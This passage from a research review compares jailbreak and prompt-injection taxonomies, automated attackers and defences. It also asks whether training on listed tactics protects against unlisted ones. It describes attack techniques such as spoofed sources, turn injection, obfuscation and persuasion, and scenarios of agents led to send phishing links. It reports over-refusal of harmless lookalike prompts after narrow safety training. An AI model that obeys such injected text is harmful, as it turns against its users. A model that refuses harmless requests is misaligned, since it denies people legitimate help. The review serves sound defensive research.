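Persuasion appeared in 18% of the conversations, while impersonation and fiction appeared in 51%. An attacker limited to persuasion would have missed most of what the students tried, but it might have been just as successful, because persuasion did about as well as the more popular families.

Most of the differences in success rate between families are too small to rank them. For example, the gap between persuasion and planted premises could easily be due to chance. The students also chose which tactics to use on which tasks. The task of breaking an arbitrary rule had an unusually high success rate of 48%, so a family that students used often on that task would look more effective than it was.

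Every attack fits this taxonomy, but that is weak evidence that people used only known tactics. Giarrusso and colleagues refined the categories using the same conversations, and their results include no category for attacks that fit none of the others.

Their follow-up test also shows that these labels are hard to reproduce. They gave GPT-5 91 successful conversations without the final answer and asked which techniques would make the model comply. Even with the taxonomy in its instructions, GPT-5 found on average only 26% of the families that people had labelled. GPT-4 had an easier task in WildTeaming, because it listed the techniques present rather than predicting which would work, but the result is still a reason to have people check automatic labels.

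### PIAtlas and live attackers

In *SoK: PIAtlas*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) also used a language model to label attacks, but they checked the labels more carefully. They study prompt injection, so their results apply only indirectly to jailbreaks. They merged twenty public datasets into a collection of 444,498 distinct attack instructions and labelled 8,663 of them.

Of the labelled records, 4,663 are templates from thirteen benchmarks, which the paper calls curated data. The other 4,000 are a sample from LLMail-Inject, a contest in which people attacked a simulated email assistant and could adjust to its defences. Claude Opus 5.5 assigned the labels and quoted the words that supported each one. The first author also labelled 300 of the records without seeing the model's answers. Agreement between the two sets of labels was 0.97 for broad classes and 0.92 for individual techniques, where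 1 is perfect.

PIAtlas has six classes, divided into 34 techniques and 131 narrower forms. Each class covers one part of a text that an attacker can change without changing the request.

| Class | What the attacker changes | Curated templates | Live contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | Where the text seems to come from | 35% | 76% |
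| Obfuscation | How easily a filter can read the text | 5% | 69% |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | 29% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | The role or situation | 14% | 4% |
| Output coercion | The form of the answer | 8% | 12% |

Live attackers used spoofing, obfuscation and social engineering far more often than the benchmarks do. The first author's labels suggest that Claude slightly overcounted obfuscation and social engineering. Correcting for this lowers their rates in the live contest to 63% and 59%, respectively, but every large difference remains.

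Scenario framing was rare in the contest, but half of the students' conversations used impersonation or fiction. The tactics people choose depend on the target and the goal, so a list that perfectly records one group's attacks could still be a poor guide to another group's.

The six classes also show that a borrowed list can be narrow. Damianakis and Psounis place all forty persuasion techniques of Zeng and colleagues in one class, social engineering. By the same definitions, Rainbow Teaming's ten styles would fall into three classes. Slang, technical terms, misspellings, word play and dialects would count as obfuscation; role play, hypotheticals and history as scenario framing; and authority and emotion as social engineering. Neither list includes structural spoofing, which three quarters of the live attacks used.

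Other lists often leave out spoofing as well. Of 29 earlier taxonomies that the paper compares in detail, only eight name it as a category. This is probably the best evidence here that human attackers rely on a tactic that lists tend to omit. It applies more clearly to prompt injection, where an attacker gains a lot by making text look as if it came from a trusted source, than to ordinary jailbreaks, where the attacker is already the user.

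However, the six classes don't seem to leave anything out. Damianakis and Psounis examined 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes, and none needed a seventh class. But about half of the categories (709) described something other than how an attack is written, such as its goal or delivery. Any text that fits none of the other five classes also counts as instruction manipulation, so a new tactic can be classified without anyone noticing that it is new.

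Some tactics that people invent may also fall outside any list of wordings. The paper reviews thirteen publicly disclosed attacks on real products and finds that none needed more than three classes. Much of the attackers' ingenuity went into delivering the text or hiding it from human readers. Jailbreaks that unfold over a conversation are similar, since leading a model gradually towards a request depends more on the order of the messages than on the wording of any one.

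### The mixtures people use

The most consistent difference between human attacks and lists that apply one tactic at a time is that people combine tactics. Prompts in the chat logs averaged about six tactics, but the labels overcount tactics, so the true average is probably lower. The students' conversations averaged almost two labels from the table's nine rows, and many used several techniques within one family.

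In PIAtlas, the median curated template combines three techniques from two classes. The contest attacks mixed more classes, with only 23% using one or two, compared with 77% of the curated templates. One benchmark accounts for part of this gap, because it supplies 2,000 of the 4,663 curated templates and none of its templates uses more than two classes. Without it, the curated share is still about 59%.

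In PIAtlas's terms, an attacker that only adds persuasion to a plain instruction combines two classes at most. Over three quarters of the contest attacks were more complex than that. Two thirds of the contest attacks used social engineering, so the persuasion list covers a tactic that people value, but it doesn't include combining that tactic with a spoofed source and disguised wording.

Adding the missing tactics to the list would solve only part of the problem, because attackers also combine tactics. The 35 tactics that the WildTeaming researchers found by hand can form over 1.6 million different sets of six. Damianakis and Psounis are more optimistic because attackers favour a small number of pairings between classes, and a tester could work through those. Attackers do favour few pairings, but the curated templates alone contain 631 different sets of classes and techniques, with about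 seven templates for each. Labelling errors inflate the number of sets, since Claude and the first author chose exactly the same techniques for only 56% of the records they both labelled. Even so, a tester who tried every pair of classes could miss many of the combinations already in public datasets.

It's less clear that mixing techniques makes human attacks succeed. Only 1.4% of the distinct contest submissions achieved their goal, so the labels mostly describe failed attempts. Giarrusso and colleagues found that the most effective pair of techniques combined prefix injection, which often means telling the model how to begin its answer, with placing a harmful goal beside a legitimate one. It worked in 6 of 20 conversations, or 30%. But prefix injection worked 31% of the time across all the combinations that included it, so there is no sign that the second technique helped.

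A direct test would be to take successful human attacks, remove one tactic at a time, and send each version to the same model many times. If most attacks still worked with only one tactic left, testers could use a list one entry at a time and miss little of importance. If the attacks failed, testers would also need to record which tactics people combine and in what order.

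## Does working through a list find more than chasing success?

*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) compared an attacker that works through a list of techniques with attackers built to chase success. It tested prompt injection, so its results apply to jailbreaks only by analogy. The tendency to repeat a successful attack probably carries over, since Tava found it in jailbreaks too. The ranking of individual techniques may differ for jailbreaks, because some, such as imitating a trusted source, suit prompt injection better.

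### A sweep with 132 entries

The main tests use AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agents that do banking, book travel, and handle messages and documents. Each of its 949 scenarios pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. In one, the user asks the agent to summarise an online article and send the summary to a colleague. The attacker controls some text on the article's web page and wants the agent to send the colleague a phishing link. A program checks whether the agent did so, so the results don't depend on a judge's idea of harm.

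Damianakis and Psounis's attacker, AutoPI, first tries the benchmark's own standard attack, which is human-written. If that fails, it tries 132 narrow forms of technique one at a time. All but one come from PIAtlas, the same researchers' taxonomy, and they added the other for this sweep. For each form, a language model reads a definition and an example, then writes one short line that uses the form to pursue the attacker's goal. The forms the researchers expected to work best mostly come first.

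If the whole sweep fails, AutoPI returns to the failed lines. A judge reads what the agent did and gives a reason for each failure, such as that the agent treated the line as data and ignored it. The language model then writes up to three new versions of the line, keeping the same form but trying a different angle. AutoPI stops at the first success and makes at most 1 + 132 × 4 = 529 attempts on each scenario.

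The researchers compared this full sweep with three attackers designed to maximise success:

- Climbing the Hill (CtH) uses an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning against a series of increasingly robust targets.
- PIMiner builds a strategy library before the test, as AutoDAN-Turbo does. Its library for AgentDojo came from practice on the same benchmark and the same target.
- AutoDojo has a language model rewrite its injections repeatedly for the target, with no training beforehand.

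AutoPI was also run without the list. This version rewrites the standard attack up to 600 times, using the same language model and the same kind of feedback as the full sweep.

The researchers gave each attacker roughly the computing power that the full sweep had used. Giving each the same number of attempts would have been unfair, because a PIMiner attempt uses about 24 times as much computing power as an AutoPI attempt. The computing limit allowed CtH 41 attempts per scenario and PIMiner 32. AutoDojo used about three times its share.

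Training CtH would have taken an estimated 78 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) on the researchers' machines, more than the 51 that the sweep used in total. The researchers spread these hours over all of CtH's attempts on two benchmarks, so the AgentDojo budget includes only about 31 of them. That is reasonable for a tester who will reuse the trained attacker many times, but it favors CtH if the tester needs it only once.

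To count techniques, Damianakis and Psounis took the first successful injection from each scenario that an attacker broke. Three separate calls to Claude Opus 5.5 labelled each text and quoted the words that supported each label. They gave the model only the text, not the name of the attacker or the technique AutoPI had requested. A technique counted if at least two of the three calls found it. The provider's safety filter blocked some of the labelling, which removed about 10% of PIMiner's successes on AgentDojo and 5% of CtH's. Either attacker's count could therefore be missing a rare technique.

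This labelling also helps test an assumption behind Rainbow Teaming's archive, that each prompt uses the style the program requested. Of the lines that succeeded in AutoPI's first pass through the list, only 78% showed the requested technique. A different language model might follow instructions better or worse, but an archive without such a check could easily list the wrong tactic for a fifth of its entries.

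### More scenarios or more techniques

The target in the main comparison was Qwen3.6-35B, an open model from Alibaba. The second column of the table gives the share of scenarios each attacker broke within its budget. The third gives technique coverage, the number of PIAtlas techniques that appear in at least one of the attacker's successful injections. The last column estimates how many techniques would appear in a random sample of 98 of each attacker's successes.

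| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Techniques, out of 34 | Techniques in 98 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attack, one attempt | 10.4% | 5 | 5.0 |
| AutoPI, full sweep | 42.9% | 31 | 22.9 |
| AutoPI, rewriting the standard attack | 68.2% | 20 | 14.9 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 | 20.4 |
| CtH | 84.1% | 21 | 16.5 |

CtH broke almost twice as many scenarios as the full sweep but succeeded with ten fewer techniques. Its first attempt broke 42.6% of the scenarios, about as many as the sweep broke with up to 529 attempts. CtH is clearly the better tool for testing whether an attacker can succeed.

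But CtH's successful attacks mostly used the same approach. Over 99% of them included a claim of authority, and 95% argued that the agent had an obligation to act. The labels record only what a text contains, so they can't show that the claim of authority convinced the agent. However, because almost all the successes included such a claim, CtH provides very little information about whether the agent would resist an attack without one.

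The technique counts come from longer runs in which PIMiner and CtH had 100 attempts per scenario, so a shortage of attempts doesn't explain the rivals' lower coverage. AutoDojo, which doesn't support the largest and hardest group of scenarios, also reached 21 techniques. Together the three rivals covered 28, so a tester could get much of the variety by running several attackers that each chase success. In these runs, using all three took roughly four times as many GPU-hours as the sweep.

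CtH and PIMiner differ from the sweep in many ways besides the list, including their training and the models that write their attacks, so the two versions of AutoPI make a cleaner comparison. With 529 attempts each, the version that rewrites the standard attack broke 67.0% of the scenarios and covered 20 techniques, while the sweep broke 42.9% and covered 31. By the hundredth attempt, rewriting had covered all 20 of its techniques and the sweep had covered 24 of its 31.

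Some of the rewriting version's advantage came from its starting point. The standard attack was written for AgentDojo, and 99% of the successful rewrites kept at least one of its techniques. Damianakis and Psounis reused the same attack on IPI Arena, a set of 41 scenarios from a public contest, where it broke none. Rewriting the attack broke 12 scenarios, and the sweep broke 14. The difference is too small to prove much, but it suggests that a list is most useful to an attacker that doesn't already have a good attack to improve.

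Feedback also mattered. When AutoPI tried each entry on the list only once, it broke 24.4% of the AgentDojo scenarios and covered 26 techniques. When it also went back over its failures, it broke 42.9% and covered 31. Some of the gain could come from the extra attempts, since the limit rose from 133 to 529, but the list gave only modest results until AutoPI could also adapt each entry to the target.

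### Equal samples and a harder target

Coverage tends to rise with the number of successes, so Damianakis and Psounis also compared samples with equal numbers of successes. With 98 successes each, the full sweep covers 2.5 more techniques than PIMiner, down from nine more in the original comparison.

One reason is that the standard attack, which AutoPI always tries first, produced 98 of the sweep's roughly 400 successes, so about a quarter of any random sample of them is the same text with a different goal filled in. Among scenarios that the standard attack didn't break, the sweep covers 26.0 techniques in 132 successes, compared with 20.8 for PIMiner and 17.1 for CtH. This comparison is better for judging the list, because the list wasn't used to write the standard attack.

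The other reason is that PIMiner puts more techniques into each injection. A sample of eight PIMiner successes contains 14.3 techniques, compared with 10.1 for the sweep, and the sweep leads only in samples of about 60 or more. On IPI Arena, where no attacker had more than 13 labelled successes, PIMiner led by 16.9 techniques to 8.8 in samples of eight. But if a text contains five techniques, any of them could be the reason it succeeded, so PIMiner's count may include techniques that made no difference.

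PIMiner's mixtures are also closer to what people write. AutoPI's sweep requests one form at a time, and trying every pair would take 8,646 lines per scenario before any rewriting. Damianakis and Psounis suggest pairing only the most promising forms, but they haven't tested this.

Claude Haiku 5.5 was much harder to break. The sweep succeeded in 6 of 97 scenarios, and CtH and PIMiner in 5 each. The standard attack had already broken 4, and rewriting it without the list also broke 6. The paper's summary correctly describes the sweep's success rate as 20% to 50% higher than its rivals', but the difference is one or two scenarios. These runs weren't matched for cost either.

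The coverage figures for Haiku are based on the same few successes. The sweep covered nine techniques, compared with seven for CtH and four for PIMiner, but the standard attack accounts for five of the nine. The results show that Haiku 5.5 resisted all of these attackers well, but they provide almost no evidence about whether a list helps against a well-protected target.

### Why leaving out a technique flatters the target

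Damianakis and Psounis argue that the number of techniques matters even if CtH breaks more scenarios with fewer, because an attacker needs only one that works and a target is therefore no safer than its weakest point.

Let R(c) be the share of scenarios in which the target survives the best possible attacker that uses only techniques from class c. If a tester tries the classes in a set S, and C is the set of all classes that exist, then

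min R(c) over S ≥ min R(c) over C.

Suppose a model resists role play in 90% of scenarios, claims of authority in 80%, and text that imitates a trusted source in 40%. A tester who leaves out the third class will report a worst case of 80% instead of 40%. Leaving out a class either has no effect on the reported worst case or makes the model look safer than it is.

An attacker who can use several classes may break more scenarios than the most effective class does alone, because different classes may break different scenarios. If authority claims also broke half of the scenarios that survived imitation of a trusted source, an attacker who used both would leave only 20% unbroken.

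Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood an attacker limited to one technique much less often than it withstood a general adaptive attacker. Damianakis and Psounis cite Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in which the model withstood the general attacker in 60% of scenarios, with 150 attempts allowed for each. The figure was 36% when the attacker could use only turn injection, which makes planted text look like a new turn in the conversation.

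In the AgentDojo results, more varied attacks broke fewer scenarios. Here, restricting the attacker to a named technique broke more of them. An ideal general attacker would have done at least as well as the restricted one, because it could have used turn injection whenever that worked best, but the real one presumably spent its attempts on other approaches. This is a strong argument for testing techniques one at a time, though it is a single result about a technique that was probably chosen because it was unusually effective. Most techniques on a list would do worse than a general attacker.

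The worst-class argument applies to lists too. If the taxonomy omits the class of attack to which the target is most vulnerable, a complete sweep will make the target look safer than it is, just as a narrow search would. The argument also assumes the best possible attacker within each class, since a target that resists a badly written emotional appeal may still fail against a good one.

### Vulnerabilities that a success rate hides

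*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar difference between success and variety in another test of prompt injection. Its attacker has two parts, both language models. The Explore expert looks for new kinds of weakness, and the Exploit expert confirms and extends promising ones. The researchers count a vulnerability as unique if no earlier success had the same combination of consequence, injection method and location of the planted text.

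| Version | Attack success rate | Unique vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

A tester who looked only at success rates would choose the version without the Explore expert and miss most of the vulnerabilities. But the design exaggerates the difference somewhat, because that version could only pursue ideas from its initial survey of the agent and had little chance of finding other vulnerabilities.

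These results also don't directly test a list of tactics, because ASPIRE starts with some common manipulation tactics but adds others to suit the agent it is attacking. The 81 unique vulnerabilities don't represent 81 ways of persuading or deceiving an agent, since two of them can share a tactic, for example if the same false notice works once in an email and once in a calendar entry.

Success rates can also mislead people who are choosing a defence. He and colleagues found that MELON, a published defence, barely changed the success rate, from 52.4% to 51.0%. PI-Guard, another published defence, lowered it to 42.0%. But Damianakis and Psounis point out that MELON removed more of the unique vulnerabilities, 18.8% compared with 12.5% for PI-Guard. Neither defence reduced the number of injection methods that worked.

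An attacker could also pursue variety without a fixed list. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Google rewards the automated attacker it uses on Gemini 4 for finding new manipulation techniques instead of new wordings. OpenAI instead used many defenders to keep GPT-Red from settling on a narrow class of attacks. Google hasn't published the categories it uses or how many of them its attacker covers, so outsiders can't compare its approach with working through a list.

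### Scoring a list against itself

AutoPI's coverage score is partly circular because it counts techniques from PIAtlas, which AutoPI also uses to write its attacks. Wang, Xue and colleagues had the same problem when they rewarded their jailbreak attacker for filling a grid and then compared it with other attackers on that grid.

Hiding the attacker's identity from the labelling model prevents one kind of bias, but CtH would still get no credit for discovering a tactic that PIAtlas doesn't contain, because the labels cover only listed techniques. A perfect score of 34 would mean that every listed technique can work on the target, but the list could still be incomplete.

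The score also depends on how the list is divided. PIAtlas has eight obfuscation techniques but only three for controlling the form of an answer, so an attacker that is good at obfuscation can score higher than one that is good at controlling form. Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge that another taxonomy would give different results. Relabelling the same attacks with someone else's taxonomy would be a simple way to measure the difference.

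They did check the result with two measures that use no taxonomy. They replaced the attacker's goal in each successful injection with a placeholder, then used an encoder to turn each text into numbers representing its meaning. From these they calculated the average distance between two injections and an effective number of distinct injections. For 98 texts, the effective number would be 1 if they were all identical and 98 if they had nothing in common.

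The results depended on the encoder. With an encoder instructed to focus on rhetorical strategy, the sweep's injections were slightly further apart than PIMiner's (0.47 against 0.45), and both attackers had an effective number of 9.7. With a second encoder without that instruction, PIMiner was ahead on both measures, with an effective number of 13.9 against at most 11.8 for the sweep.

As with the technique counts, the sweep does better in scenarios that the standard attack didn't break, where it beat its rivals on both measures with both encoders. With the first encoder, its effective number was 14.9 and PIMiner's was 10.1. So working through the list probably produced attacks that differ in more than their PIAtlas labels. But the advantage is smaller than 31 techniques against 22 would suggest, and distances between texts are an imperfect measure because superficial edits can increase them.

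The check also can't detect whether an attack falls outside the list. A large distance between two injections may only mean that they use two very different listed techniques.

### Listed techniques that the sweep couldn't use

The full sweep never succeeded with three of the 34 techniques: fragmentation, rewording and emotional appeal. Each of these worked for at least one rival, though no rival had instructions to work through PIAtlas. The version of AutoPI that only rewrote the standard attack also succeeded with one of the three.

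A few successes could have changed this result, since AutoPI stops as soon as it breaks a scenario and may never reach the techniques near the end of its list. Obfuscation comes late in the list, so the sweep had fewer chances to succeed with fragmentation. Of the 132 forms, 54 appeared in none of the sweep's successes, but this doesn't show that the target resists all 54.

Emotional appeal is harder to explain by a missing list entry, because it is on PIAtlas, and both Zeng and colleagues and Samvelyan and colleagues include versions of it. The model writing AutoPI's attacks may have been bad at it, or the format may have been too short. The sweep's successful lines had a median of 31 words, compared with 112 for PIMiner and 219 for CtH, and it's hard to make a moving appeal in a sentence or two that also has to contain the attacker's instruction.

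## Does training on listed tactics protect against others?

Developers pair each attack that their red-teamers find with a refusal and fine-tune the model on the pairs, so the training data lacks any tactic the red-teamers never tried. Such a tactic will probably still work if the model learns to recognise the wording of the training attacks. Training could protect against it if the model instead learns to identify the harmful request that an attack disguises.

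Many published tests don't show whether training on listed tactics protects against others, because their new prompts use the same tactics as the training data. A better test is to leave some tactics out of training entirely, then attack the model with them. Some researchers instead let an attacker search for whatever still works on the trained model. This is a stricter test of security, but the attacker may succeed with a tactic that was in the training data.

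### Old prompts and a fresh search

Samvelyan and colleagues ran Rainbow Teaming against Llama 2 7B until they had 15 archives, or 1,500 prompts. They used 12 archives for training and kept three for testing. A larger Llama 2 model wrote a safe refusal for each of the 1,200 training prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned the 7B model on these prompts and refusals. GPT-4 judged 92% of the 300 test prompts successful before the fine-tuning and 0.3%, or about one prompt, afterwards.

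The researchers then ran the whole search again on the fine-tuned model. After 2,000 rounds, 39% of the prompts in the new archive worked.

The 0.3% comes from an easy test, because each test prompt shared its attack style and risk category with 12 training prompts that the same program had written. The search had also chosen test prompts that targeted weaknesses in the original model, and the fine-tuning then addressed those weaknesses. The fresh search looked for the weaknesses that remained, so 39% is a much better guide to how the model would fare against a determined attacker.

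The fresh search used the same ten attack styles, so neither figure measures protection against unlisted tactics. The 39% suggests that a model can stay vulnerable to a tactic even after training on 120 examples of it, though some of the new prompts may have used tactics other than those they were labeled with. Samvelyan and colleagues expect further rounds of attack and training to lower the rate.

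They also report that PAIR's success rate on JailbreakBench fell from 14% to 0%, and they describe this as protection against a different kind of attack. PAIR has no list of tactics, but Zeng and colleagues observe that it often ends up using invented scenes and personas, which are close to Rainbow Teaming's hypotheticals and role play. The 14% was also measured with Llama Guard, which gave a much higher figure than the benchmark's own measure. The fall to zero is encouraging, but it's weak evidence that the training protects against new tactics.

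The fine-tuning did little damage to the model's general abilities. Its score fell from 22.4% to 21.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 41.2% to 40.5% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Its helpfulness score, assigned by another model, fell from 0.518 to 0.513, which Samvelyan and colleagues attribute to training only on attacks. These scores don't measure whether the model now refuses harmless questions that use slang or role play.

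### Learning the wording or the request

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* tests for that problem. The researchers used the tactics they had mined from chat logs to build WildJailbreak, a training set of 262,000 examples. About half of the requests are harmful and the rest are harmless, and both groups include plain requests and requests that a model had rewritten to look like jailbreaks. They mixed 200,000 of these examples with 300,000 ordinary ones and used the mix to train the version of Llama 2 7B that had no safety training. They also tried leaving out parts of the safety data.

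The table shows how often the resulting models gave harmful answers to three kinds of request, and how often they refused harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks.

| Safety data | Plain harmful requests | New WildJailbreak attacks | Templates shared online | Harmless lookalikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| Plain requests, harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
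| Harmful jailbreaks only | 32.1% | 1.0% | 44.3% | 54.8% |
| Jailbreaks and harmless lookalikes | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |

The new WildJailbreak attacks come from the same process as the training data, so the low rates in that column show protection against new prompts that use known tactics. The shared templates are a somewhat harder test because they come from a different source, though many of their tactics probably also appear in the chat logs.

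The third and fourth rows are the most informative. After training on harmful jailbreaks alone, the model resisted almost all of the new WildJailbreak attacks, but it also refused more than half of the harmless lookalikes, and 44.3% of the shared templates still worked. It had apparently learned to refuse prompts written in the style of its training data. When harmless lookalikes were added to the training data, style no longer indicated which prompts to refuse, and success with the shared templates fell to 16.0%. Some of the improvement may have come from more data, but the results suggest that training on a list of tactics protects more broadly when the data also includes harmless uses of them.

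Training on the full mix had little effect on ordinary use. The model refused 8.8% of the harmless questions in XSTest, a test for excessive caution, compared with 8.4% when trained without safety data. Its chat quality rose on one benchmark and fell slightly on another.

More safety data also helped. Just 2,000 examples made a large difference, but the model needed far more, up to 60,000 mixed with 150,000 ordinary examples, to respond properly to over 95% of test requests, both harmful and harmless. The researchers drew tactics at random for each example, so a larger set probably also contained more tactics and more combinations of them. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from variety.

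### Removing the persuasion

Zeng and colleagues tried to protect models from persuasive prompts without retraining them. One defence was a system prompt telling the model that it isn't easily persuaded and knows right from wrong. Another had GPT-4 summarise each prompt so that the target model would see only the core request. For a third, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to summarise prompts, using pairs of persuasive prompts and the plain requests behind them, with some harmless requests mixed in.

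They also tried the defences on PAIR and on GCG, which adds a calculated string of mostly meaningless characters to a request. The table gives the share of requests for which each attack succeeded. GCG's results are for GPT-3.5 because GCG never worked on GPT-4. MT-Bench rates the quality of a model's conversation out of 10.

| Defence | Persuasion, GPT-4 | PAIR, GPT-4 | GCG, GPT-3.5 | MT-Bench, GPT-4 |
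|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 54% | 86% | 8.97 |
| Instruction to resist persuasion | 38% | 14% | 0% | 8.85 |
| Ordinary summariser | 46% | 20% | 8% | 6.51 |
| Fine-tuned summariser | 2% | 6% | 8% | 6.65 |

The defences also worked well against PAIR and GCG, so Zeng and colleagues suggest that all jailbreaks, including GCG's strings, may be forms of persuasion. The results have simpler explanations. Reminding a model that it knows right from wrong could make it more cautious about any suspicious prompt. A summary removes whatever surrounds the request, whether an emotional story or a string of nonsense, and these models already refuse most plain requests.

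The summariser trained on the persuasion list lowered the success rate of persuasion attacks on GPT-4 by 44 percentage points more than the one without that training, and PAIR's by 14 more. It did not lower GCG's success rate on GPT-3.5 any further. Most of the protection against attacks that don't use a persuasion list therefore came from summarising, and the training mainly helped against the tactics it covered.

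Both summarisers made GPT-4 much less useful, presumably because they also cut details from harmless requests. The instruction barely reduced quality, but persuasion still worked for more than a third of the requests. The persuasive prompts came from the earlier attack experiment, so these rates don't show how well the defences would work against an attacker that adapted to them.

Giarrusso and colleagues tested whether their taxonomy could help a model detect jailbreak attempts. They showed GPT-5 the user's side of 91 successful jailbreak conversations and asked whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. It recognised 65.9% of the attempts without the taxonomy and 78.0% with the taxonomy in its instructions. They didn't train a detector, because they considered their dataset too small.

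With the taxonomy, GPT-5 caught 13 attempts it had previously missed and missed two it had previously caught, so the improvement is probably real. But the researchers had refined the taxonomy on conversations from the same collection, so the test is weak evidence about tactics missing from the taxonomy. The test also included no harmless conversations. A long list of jailbreak techniques could make a detector flag more conversations of every kind, and without harmless ones in the test, that would look like an improvement.

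### Leaving whole tactics out

Tests that leave one kind of attack out of training are more common now, but they vary in how much that attack differs from the ones used in training.

*AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that selects and rescales some of a model's attention heads, the components that determine which parts of a text influence one another. With its usual training mix of plain harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks and GCG attacks, the defence rejected 96.6% of attacks on average. It rejected 96.4% when trained on plain harmful requests alone, 98.3% when trained on only the human-written jailbreaks, and 97.2% when trained on only GCG.

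This is good evidence that a model can resist kinds of attack missing from its training data, although an average could hide weaker resistance to one kind. The result contrasts with *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, where 57.5% of the WildJailbreak attacks still worked after training on plain requests. The two studies used different methods and attacks, and WildJailbreak's attacks combine several tactics, which may make the request harder to find.

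A near-perfect result can also mean that the left-out attacks were much like the others. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tested a detector for attempts to make a model reveal its hidden instructions. With one of four attack families left out of training at a time, the detector caught 99.98% of the left-out attacks with no false alarms. Each family came from a different published attack method, but two methods can easily use the same tactics. All four families also had the same goal, and the detector may have learned to recognise that.

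In *ARMOR*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2025) tried to build a defender that doesn't depend on knowing every tactic. They compiled a library of tactics from earlier lists, including Zeng and colleagues' persuasion techniques. Their model compares a prompt with the library to identify a likely tactic, works out the request behind it, then checks that request against a safety policy. During training, they randomly removed unrelated tactics from the library so that the model would learn to use whatever list it received instead of memorising one.

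Zhao and colleagues report that attacks using tactics absent from training never succeeded. Developers can add a new tactic to the library without retraining the model, but blocking a tactic the library describes would be weaker evidence of protection against unlisted tactics than blocking one it omits.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the model against AutoDAN-Turbo and another attacker that refines its prompts. These attacks succeeded 6% of the time, compared with more than 40% on other models trained to reason about safety. AutoDAN-Turbo also draws on the forty persuasion techniques, so the model's training probably covered some of its strategies, although Zhao and colleagues treat both attackers as sources of unfamiliar jailbreaks. The result is strong evidence that the model resists capable attackers, but weaker evidence that it resists new tactics.

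*SoK* reports that fine-tuning older models lowered attack success by 27.9% on *HarmBench* and by 26.1% on a new set of requests chosen to have little overlap with *HarmBench*. The protection carried over to new harmful requests, but these results don't show whether it would carry over to new tactics.

The best argument for training on a broad list is that new attacks may be mostly old ones recombined. Damianakis and Psounis cite *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, by Dabas and colleagues (2026), which found that models resisted unseen jailbreaks better when their training attacks covered more skills, even with the same amount of data. If that holds generally, a list can be useful without containing every future attack, as long as it covers most of the skills those attacks combine.

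### Training on two templates

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, report a case where training may have made a model more vulnerable to attacks outside its training data. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to resist prompt injection, using fixed attack templates and attacks from RL-Hammer, an attacker trained with reinforcement learning. RL-Hammer wasn't rewarded for variety, and its attacks clustered on two templates. After training, the success rate of InjecAgent, a family of attacks that wasn't in the data, rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

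That is about 21 extra successes in 420 scenarios, which could be chance. The comparison is also between the model before and after all of the training, so it can't show that the clustered attacks caused the rise. A version trained only on the fixed templates would have been a useful control.

Across five families that He, Wang and colleagues treat as unseen, the average success rate fell from 33.3% to 19.6%. Much of this drop may not reflect protection against new attacks, because two of the five are the templates on which RL-Hammer's attacks had clustered. If training almost eliminated those two, that alone could account for most of the drop.

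The training also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the model completed when nobody was attacking it, from 61.9% to 49.5%. An adaptive search still succeeded 40.0% of the time, down from 57.5% before training.

Training another version of the model to reason before each action about whether the action followed from the user's task helped more. The attack success rate across the five families fell to 4.2%, and the adaptive search's success rate fell to 27.5%. This version also completed more ordinary tasks than the one without reasoning. It seems to have learned something closer to a general rule, which requires fewer examples of each tactic.

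He, Wang and colleagues also tried to make the training attacks more varied without a fixed list. A language model describes the strategy behind each attack, and the program builds a dictionary of recurring elements from these descriptions. Another model then rates from 1 to 5 how well the dictionary explains a new attack, and the attacker earns a reward of

1 − (rating − 1)/4.

The attacker receives a bonus ranging from 0 for a fully familiar attack to 1 for an unfamiliar one, in addition to the reward for success. The program updates the dictionary regularly, so a new strategy stops earning the bonus once the attacker has used it.

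They trained new defenders on attacks from successive stages of this process and tested them on a family of attacks missing from those stages. With the variety reward, the success rate of those unseen attacks fell from 50% against the first defender to 20% against the last. Without it, the rate rose from 20% to 25%. The trends favour the variety reward, but the two runs started with very different success rates and ended within five points of each other.

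The finished defender's training combined varied attacks, reasoning and further reinforcement learning. Six adaptive attackers succeeded against it 2.9% of the time on average, compared with 32.1% against the untrained model. The test used only 40 scenarios, and the most successful attacker succeeded in three of them. Still, this result is a much better sign than a low score on old prompts, because the attackers could look for tactics that the training had missed.

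Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which Damianakis and Psounis cite, also describes a gap. Early versions of the model had learned to recognise injections in tool results, but the training made them more likely to obey instructions planted in text that a user had pasted into the conversation. A list of tactics might not have revealed this gap, because it concerned where the attack appeared.

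### Failed attacks as training data

An attack can be useful for training even if it fails. In *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared ten categories of attack on Llama 3 8B. For each category, they measured how often the attacks worked on the undefended model and how much safer the model became when its prompt included examples from that category. Role play never worked, yet its examples gave the second-largest improvement. Optimised strings like GCG's worked most often, but their examples gave the seventh-largest improvement.

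The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.215, where 1 means identical rankings. Ten categories are too few to measure it precisely, and examples in a prompt may not have the same effect as training. But the role-play result is a good reason to keep a list, because an attacker that saved only its successes would have had no role-play examples to pass on to the defender.

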